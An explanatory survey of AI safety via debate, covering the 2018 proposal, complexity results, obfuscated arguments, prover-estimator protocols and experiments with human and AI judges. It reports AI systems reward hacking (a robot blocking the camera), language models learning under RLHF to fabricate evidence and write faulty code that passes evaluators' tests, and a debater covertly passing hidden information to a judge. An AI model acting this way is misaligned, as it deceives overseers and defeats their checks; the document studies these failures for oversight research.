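# AI debate as a route to honest AI, from the 2018 proposal to the UK AI Security Institute's safety case

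## How is debate supposed to make an AI tell the truth?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer honestly when their human supervisors cannot check the answers. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system that wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the idea at the AI company OpenAI. It belongs to a field called scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check. (Some researchers also use "debate" for group discussions in which several models compare answers and revise them. Those discussions reward nobody for winning and are a separate subject.)

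Developers need a method like debate because of how they train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards whatever scored well. Video games have a built-in score, but most useful work doesn't, so developers ask people to rate the system's output and turn the ratings into rewards. This relies on the assumption, stated in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still recognise a good one.

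When raters cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards the appearance of good work. In one experiment in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to hold its hand in front of the camera, where it blocked the view and looked to the human raters like a successful grip. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

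Language models can do the same with arguments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitate human approval, then asked people to check the output. The evaluators had three minutes for each question about a long text and ten minutes for each computer program. Training raised the approval rate by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the questions and by 14.3 on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' false positives (wrong answers they accepted as right) rose by 24.1 points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs. The trained models cherry-picked or fabricated evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. But the models learned to mislead through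 an ordinary training procedure that wasn't intended to teach them to.

### The game

One remedy is to have a second AI point out flaws in the first one's answer, but an alleged flaw may itself be hard to judge, and so may a flaw in that flaw. In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Irving recalled that stacking explanations on explanations had seemed ridiculous to him until AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, showed how strong a system could become by playing a game. An AI that looks for flaws and another that looks for flaws in those flaws are opponents in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Machine learning is good at such games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, used a single design to learn Go, chess and shogi through self-play, that is, by playing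 against itself.

The debate game of 2018 runs as follows:

1. Both debaters, by convention Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The winner gets the reward and the loser pays for it, so each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

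The debate is mainly for training. After training, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer. Because human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the human verdict and using it to judge most of the training debates.

The argument that debate favours the truth depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", called the truth advantage. This is an assumption about a given judge and a given kind of question, and Irving and colleagues call it an empirical matter. If it holds, they hope for three more things. First, both debaters should try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, meaning any state in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Second, self-play should find something close to such an equilibrium and stay near it. Third, the resulting systems should be about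 as capable as systems trained with no safety measures, because otherwise developers would have a reason to skip the method.

Unlike in a courtroom or a school debating contest, the debaters choose what to argue for, so neither is assigned a lie. If Alice opens with the true answer and the truth advantage holds, Bob's best move is to give the same answer, and ties between strong players should be common. If Alice opens with a falsehood, she gives Bob a winning reply, and training steers her away from doing it again. Kovařík and Carey (2019) formalize this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Once both answers are given, best play by both sides gives the remaining argument a fixed expected result, so each debater can choose its opening answer by how well that answer will survive. The game therefore selects the answer that is most defensible before this particular judge, and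 whether that answer is also true depends on the judge and the rules. Theorists have since looked for rules that give a firmer guarantee. In the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), honest play is the best strategy on each individual question whatever the opponent does.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins without the two having to discuss beaches, prices or the weather in February.

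All the points and counterpoints that bear on a question form an enormous tree, and the full justification for the right answer is the whole tree. A debate follows only one path from the root to a leaf, but that path is informative because the debaters chose it. Alice knows other arguments against Bali, and she picked the passport because she expected it to work best. If it fails, the weaker arguments would presumably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur watching two Go professionals cannot evaluate their moves but can count the score at the end, and the result of one game between strong players is evidence about the other games they could have played.

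This reasoning needs debaters who are strong and fairly evenly matched. It also needs an unusual rule, under which a debater who abandons one argument for another has conceded, and refuting a single point is enough to win even if the opponent made several. Without the rule, a liar could make ten bad arguments and force ten rebuttals, and the debate would have to cover the whole tree of arguments. The rule works poorly when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence. For these cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters attach a confidence level to each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has claimed too much confidence in it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

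### What a limited judge can decide in theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, offers a way to measure how far such a game could stretch a judge. Replace the human with an algorithm *H* that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Working alone, *H* can decide the problems in the class called P. If one AI may supply a piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, the question becomes whether there exists an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) says yes. This is the class NP, and it corresponds to ordinary training on human ratings. Now add an opponent. Alice wins a two-statement debate if there exists a statement *x* such that, for all replies *y*, the judge still sides with her. With more turns, the pattern continues:

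∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

Each "there exists" (∃) is a move by Alice, and each "for all" (∀) is a move by Bob. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues used this to prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate yields the right answer. The proof is two lines long, because it is a standard textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula, and the formula can be read directly as a debate.

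Their example is counting primes. Suppose the question is how many there are up to 16. The right answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims 7. She must say how many of the 7 are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures have to add up to 7, so at least one is false, and Bob challenges a false one. Alice must then split the count for that half in the same way.

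| Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice divides it | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four challenges, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge, who has done only a few small additions so far, checks that one number, finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and rules against her. Alice could have chosen a different number, but she had to count at least one non-prime as prime to reach her total. If she had said 6 at the start, her count for every half would have been correct and Bob would have had nothing to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes about a hundred challenges, although nobody could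 check 2¹⁰⁰ numbers one by one.

The judge can do even less work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of the question and transcript a judge must read. In their scheme, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough, with 20 to read which gate Bob means and three to check it. They proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

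Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Their algorithmic judge never makes a mistake, and their debaters have unlimited computing power. A real Bob has limited computing power and may not always be able to find the false half. This is the concern behind "obfuscated arguments", false arguments whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, raise a more basic objection. The guarantee assumes that one of the two debaters argues for the truth, but oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI can be trusted. A defender of debate could reply that training supplies the truthful debater, since whoever faces a liar gains by exposing the lie. That may be right, but the case for debate then depends less on the theorem and more on the hope that training gets close to equilibrium.

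The result also depends on what the debaters may say. Kovařík and Carey studied a simplified game in which each debater can only reveal a limited number of individual facts. Suppose the question is whether a hundred facts all hold, they do, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater would need to reveal all hundred. The liar talks about something else, and the judge ends up close to the false answer. If the honest debater could instead assert that all hundred hold and challenge the liar to name an exception, one exchange would settle the question. Alice likewise lost the argument about primes because she had to commit to broad claims that Bob could then refute.

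### The first experiment

In 2018 language models could not hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, or four in a second version. Two debaters saw the whole image. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had its six or four. The judge then chose the more likely of the two digits, and the debater who had named it won. Unlike in the proposal, the experimenters made one debater honest and the other a liar, to test whether honesty was the winning strategy.

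| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one digit | Debate, liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The debate columns show how often the honest player won, averaged over who moved first. In the committed version, the liar could try each of the nine wrong digits in a separate game and succeeded if any one fooled the judge, so the honest player's task was not easy. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter public account, explains the result with the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

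When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, it won whenever the judge guessed wrong, and it could adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed. In the four-pixel game, this removed most of the benefit of debate. An honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of the time, barely above the judge's unaided accuracy.

The experiment is weak evidence about AI systems that argue in words. The debaters could choose pixels misleadingly but could not lie about them. They were also untrained. A search program picked their moves, with 10,000 trial continuations per move and full access to the judge. The experiment therefore tested selective evidence under near-perfect play, but not false statements or whether training finds good play. Irving and colleagues also had people play an informal version, with photographs of cats and dogs and a human judge who could see one pixel from each debater.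 They reported that lying was very hard because each invented detail had to fit everything around it, but they published no figures. Experiments with language models and real arguments came years later.

### The authors' own worries

Irving and colleagues discussed at length in the 2018 paper how debate might fail, starting with the judges. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so if Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may be unable to dislodge it. Irving and colleagues replied that the PSPACE result suggests a threshold of judging ability, above which the debaters' own capacity becomes the main limit. If people fall below it, developers could take a majority vote of several judges, give more weight to the better ones, train them, or keep debate away from the topics people judge badly. In 2018 there was little evidence that these measures would work.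 *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues that debate corrects a strong judge's biases but could make a weak judge's worse, because malicious arguments could win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In the 2019 interview, Irving raised a related problem that he called unresolved. If the model that stands in for the human judge must reach human level before it can train the debaters, someone has to align that model first.

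Training might also never settle on a stable strategy. If both debaters learn to be honest, they may forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One could then drift back to lying and win for a while. Developers can counter such cycles by having each debater also play against older versions of its opponent, as the first AlphaGo did, though later versions didn't need to. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play converges. Real training also won't reach perfect play. They hoped that nearly optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument but not try to mislead, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

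The last worry is probably the first one most readers had, and the paper uses it as a heading: "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" The paper answers that the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, would make things worse. The game would no longer be zero-sum, and the debaters could both earn high rewards by telling lies that fit together. The paper adds that the danger is not unique to debate, since ordinary reinforcement learning already produces systems that fool their reward functions. The experiment by Wen and colleagues later found this in language models. Debate may still be riskier, because it rewards persuasion directly and relies on an opponent's ability to rebut dishonest arguments.

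A capable opponent may not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true things to say, in what order and with what emphasis. In their mathematical model, a debater passes the judge information about an unrelated matter by shifting its probability estimates slightly, too little to lose the debate. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small deviations that persist across rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work.

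## Can a liar win with an argument that nobody can refute?

Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false half of Alice's count. A real AI system may detect that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to locate it. If Bob can't locate the mistake and the rules require him to point to it, Alice wins with a false answer.

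Researchers ran into this problem with human debaters, before language models could debate well. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were online workers who had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably couldn't answer the question themselves. When dishonest debaters found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules.

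One such trick was to make an ambiguous statement early on and choose its meaning later, once it was clear which part of the argument mattered. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced a remedy called cross-examination in *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's work in late 2019. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to anything said since. A liar must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack, or risk contradicting the copy. An AI model is easy to copy. For human debates, the researchers proposed calling in a teammate who has read the debate only up to the statement in question.

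Cross-examination also extends the 2018 theorem to NEXP, a larger class of problems that includes some with exponentially long proofs. But that result again assumes unlimited computing power. In the experiments, dishonest debaters still had a tactic that no rule could stop.

### Hiding one false step among many true ones

The tactic was to build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. Formal logic gives the simplest example of Barnes and Christiano's method. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. Nobody knows whether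 A is true, so nobody knows which assertion to attack. Alice can then split each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds, her argument has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

Their other example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a lower and an upper range, and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would need to know roughly where the smaller factor lies. If he could keep doing this as the ranges narrowed, he could factor the number.

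Cross-examination doesn't help here, because a copy of Alice knows no more about where the flaw is than Alice does. The judge can't just distrust long arguments either, because an honest argument may also need dozens of steps that all have to hold, and a liar can say of it, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it." When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics problems, the arguments had around 30 steps before they were half expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step.

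Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a flaw proves little. The physics questions worried them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no way to tell these from honest arguments. This evidence is suggestive and comes only from physics. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically".

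They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish roughly what they could by writing out the whole argument and having someone check it. Much of the 2018 theorem's appeal is then lost, because a short debate was supposed to replace a tree of arguments far too large to write down.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accepted this limit and worked out what debate can do within it. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more, on the order of *T* log *T*, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large *T* is.

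With cross-examination, the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, as in the earlier example of the million-gate circuit. Alice can't hide a flaw because she has to write out all her reasoning and Bob has time to read it.

Human judgements vary, so the protocol also has a version with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one study out and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with her estimate. This version works only if small shifts in human opinion don't add up to a different conclusion. *K* measures how much they can add up, and the number of human judgements needed grows with *K*². With the published constants, the judge would need about 20 million samples even when *K* is 1, so the theorem describes how the number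 of judgements grows rather than a practical procedure.

The method covers any polynomial-length computation that people could check by reading it in full, given enough time. It doesn't cover conclusions that an AI reaches another way and cannot turn into a checkable argument of that length. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately.

### Making the liar find the error

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol that goes back to following one path through a large argument. Its main idea is to stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, supplies the subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is, and Alice has to show that his numbers are wrong. In the version of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debate goes as follows:

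1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then offers a few subclaims that together settle the question.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
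4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule combines them into an answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she receives this answer minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse. Bob pays whatever she gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
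6. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Alice therefore gains only by predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose her main claim requires ten subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, adding that exactly one is false. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, and saying "too high" is no better. She could gain if she knew which subclaim was false, but the proof shows that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can produce estimates in which she finds no pattern to exploit.

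### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob can abuse the same freedom by spreading small doubts across a correct argument. In an example that is not from the paper, Alice has 100 independent subclaims, all true, and Bob rates each at 0.99. If her conclusion needs all of them, its probability falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, but if it needs only a majority, it stays almost certain. Bob can do even more damage by claiming that exactly one of the 100 is false. Each subclaim still has a probability of 0.99, but the chance that all hold is now zero, although a conclusion that needs only a majority still holds.

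The protocol therefore needs arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities given to subclaims don't change the final answer. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the combined answer changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. In the example, ρ is 100 when every subclaim must hold and 2 when only a majority must. The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it.

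The corrected theorem concerns yes-or-no questions for which either answer, if right, has a proof that a checker with access to human judgement can verify in polynomial time. The proof must break down over *d* levels into *q* subclaims at each step. An honest Alice can then count on an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), against any Bob, on a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, under two further assumptions:

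- **Provability.** On a fraction 1 − γ of questions, a single strategy available to Alice correctly answers the question, every subclaim and every item at the bottom level.
- **Stability.** On a fraction 1 − γ of questions, the argument is ρ-stable at every point that the debate might reach.

The protection against a dishonest Alice needs neither of these assumptions. For each strategy she might use, some Bob of limited size keeps her average reward to at most her rate of correct answers times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus an error η that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. If the only arguments available are unstable, the protocol rejects them, even when they are true, which makes it safer but less useful. This affects mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending proofs to a proof-checking program instead.

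The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level. If Bob misstates the top probability, he can shrink his error on the way down, but stability limits how quickly, and the rising stakes ensure that Alice's eventual gain outweighs her earlier losses. This implies a result about training in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then adapts to it. If provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, Alice answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time in every near-equilibrium of such training. This condition is demanding, since with ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, the result guarantees 95% accuracy only if each assumption fails on at most about two questions in a million.

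The computation Bob needs also limits the result. It includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), about a billion for ten subclaims, so each step can have only a few. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him. The model also assumes that the human judgements at the last level are correct. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair, because the protocol stops the liar from benefiting but can't help an honest debater whose only argument is fragile. The safety case sketched by the UK AI Security Institute depends on the same stability condition.

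### How much checking is unavoidable?

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the few bits that a judge must read. They also proved that this number must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the input's length if the answer depends on the whole input. Letting the judge check places at random lowers that minimum by at most about three bits. But the debaters in this work again have unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments can't arise.

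*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, deals with limited debaters and replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler method. Alice lists subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there, so he never needs to know which subclaims are false.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the ρ of stability. Each subclaim gets a weight, and any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to the weights that give this smallest sum, his chance of picking a false one when Alice is lying is at least 1/ρ.

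| What Alice claims | Sensitivity ρ | Bob's chance of hitting a false subclaim if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 subclaims are true, and all must be | 100 | at least 1% |
| All 100 are true, and a majority must be | 2 | at least 50% |
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority must be | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority must be | 50 | at least 2% |

Over *d* levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^*d*, so a developer has to run the debate about ρ^*d* times, or more by a logarithmic factor to be nearly certain of catching it. With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρ^*d* is 1,024, while a full tree with 99 subclaims per step would have more than nine billion endpoints. The paper also proves a matching lower bound. If every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ, no protocol can reliably detect a flaw with fewer than about ρ^*d* human judgements, even if Bob is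 honest and the judge sees the whole tree.

This lower bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The same assumption explains why debate needs two debaters. In a classical theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the method needs the code of the computation, so it fails when some steps are calls to a black box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found two exceptions. If the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, the judge can spot-check a number of answers that grows with 1/ε. If the black box is a simple kind of polynomial, one query is enough. The first condition is again close to stability, and there is no particular reason to expect human judgement to meet the second.

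Obfuscated arguments don't depend on treating human judgement as a black box. The RSA example involves no human judgement, only debaters who can't factor a large number. Reading the "code" of human judgement seems implausible in any case. A model trained to imitate human judges does have code, but a proof about that model would only establish the model's outputs, which may differ from people's judgements.

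### Learning what the judge wants

All these protocols show that good strategies exist. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that debate is a training method, so a theory of it should also address whether the debaters can learn those strategies. They suspect that an AI's advantage over people will come less from computing power than from having learned facts that people haven't.

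In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters never see the true answers and have to infer the judge's rule from verdicts on a series of questions. The researchers constructed a case in which opponents can end up wrong on half the questions, while debaters who cooperate to learn the rule make at most one mistake. This doesn't show that developers should let debaters cooperate, since the cooperating pair in the model wants to find the right answers. Debate exists because developers can't assume that about an AI.

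Their result on faulty judges is more troubling for debate. In ordinary online learning, *k* wrong labels cause about *k* extra mistakes once the series is long. In debate, for any number *d*, there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn with *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. These limits arise because the debaters don't know the judge's rule and have to learn it.

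## Do judges reach the truth when stronger AIs debate?

No theorem can predict how well a particular person or language model will judge a debate, so researchers have to stage debates and count the correct verdicts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly help judges answer hard questions about short stories. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clear success with AI debaters, and researchers have since tested whether it holds under harder conditions.

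### Debating a story the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues took hard questions about science-fiction stories from a reading comprehension test called QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. This design, known as information asymmetry, imitates the gap between a strong AI and a weak supervisor even if the debaters and the judge reason equally well.

Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The experimenters assigned one answer to each debater, whereas in the 2018 proposal debaters choose their own. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote an argument of up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations.

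The main comparison was consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer with no opponent. The judge can ask questions, but the AI has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

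The people were also good at knowing when they were right. On the roughly two thirds of questions where they were at least 75% confident, their accuracy rose to 94%. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. When people got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotations. In consultancy, the judge had usually failed to get the key quotation from a consultant who had no reason to offer it.

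### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

Khan and colleagues also wanted to know what happens as debaters get better at winning. They measured persuasiveness by win rate, making each debater argue both sides so that an easy side gave no advantage. They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which chess players use. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the chance that the debater rated *E*₁ wins is:

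1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about 76% of the time. The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answers, which is useful because a developer who needs debate won't know them.

The researchers made debaters more persuasive with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model, which hasn't seen the story, picks the one most likely to convince a judge. They created 20 debaters of varying strength by using several models and values of N, and by having some debaters revise their arguments after criticism. Debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate when two copies of a stronger debater faced each other. In consultancy, however, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more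 persuasive.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the lies. In a debate, selection also strengthens the liar's opponent, who has better quotations. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. AI judges picked the honest debater's answer much more often than normal when they saw only the quotations, and less often than normal when they saw only the arguments.

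### Reasons for doubt

The judges knew nothing about the story, so every verified quotation gave them new information. Debate may have helped only by showing them evidence they couldn't otherwise see, but the supervisor of a very capable AI may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate with AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judges. The judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

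The comparison with consultancy is also open to question, because the experimenters forced half of the consultants to lie. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so a consultant of similar ability that chose its own answer would usually be right. A judge who always believed it would do better than the AI judges did with debate. Forced lying is a reasonable model of an AI that can't be trusted, but it makes consultancy look worse than it would be with a mostly honest AI.

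The debaters had been trained in ways that favour honesty, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The experimenters chose tempting wrong answers and adjusted the instructions to reduce this. Judges may therefore have reached the truth partly because these models were reluctant to argue for falsehoods, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. The experimenters also did not train any debater through debate. They picked the best of 16 arguments, which puts much less pressure on a model than a long training run and gives it fewer chances to discover the judge's weaknesses.

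### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both the hidden evidence and the forced lying. Their judges saw the full problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. One model proposed its own solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. In the consultancy version, the proposer also chose its own answer but faced no critic.

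The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. It also shows, for a sample of transcripts, how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
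|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which was updated in June to include mathematics problems, the same researchers say instead that debate helps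 only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. Five pairings are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Online discussion of the same account also raised the possibility that a critic from the judge's own model family misses the same errors as the judge.

In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94–99% of cases, so the rest of the debate rarely changed the verdict. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to check answers without a full debate, but it gives little support to the 2018 proposal, which relies on longer exchanges. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so it acted more like a second checker than an opponent.

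### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people would side with whatever they already believed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements. They divided 507 people among five versions of the experiment. About half the people in each version began with a false belief about the general topic.

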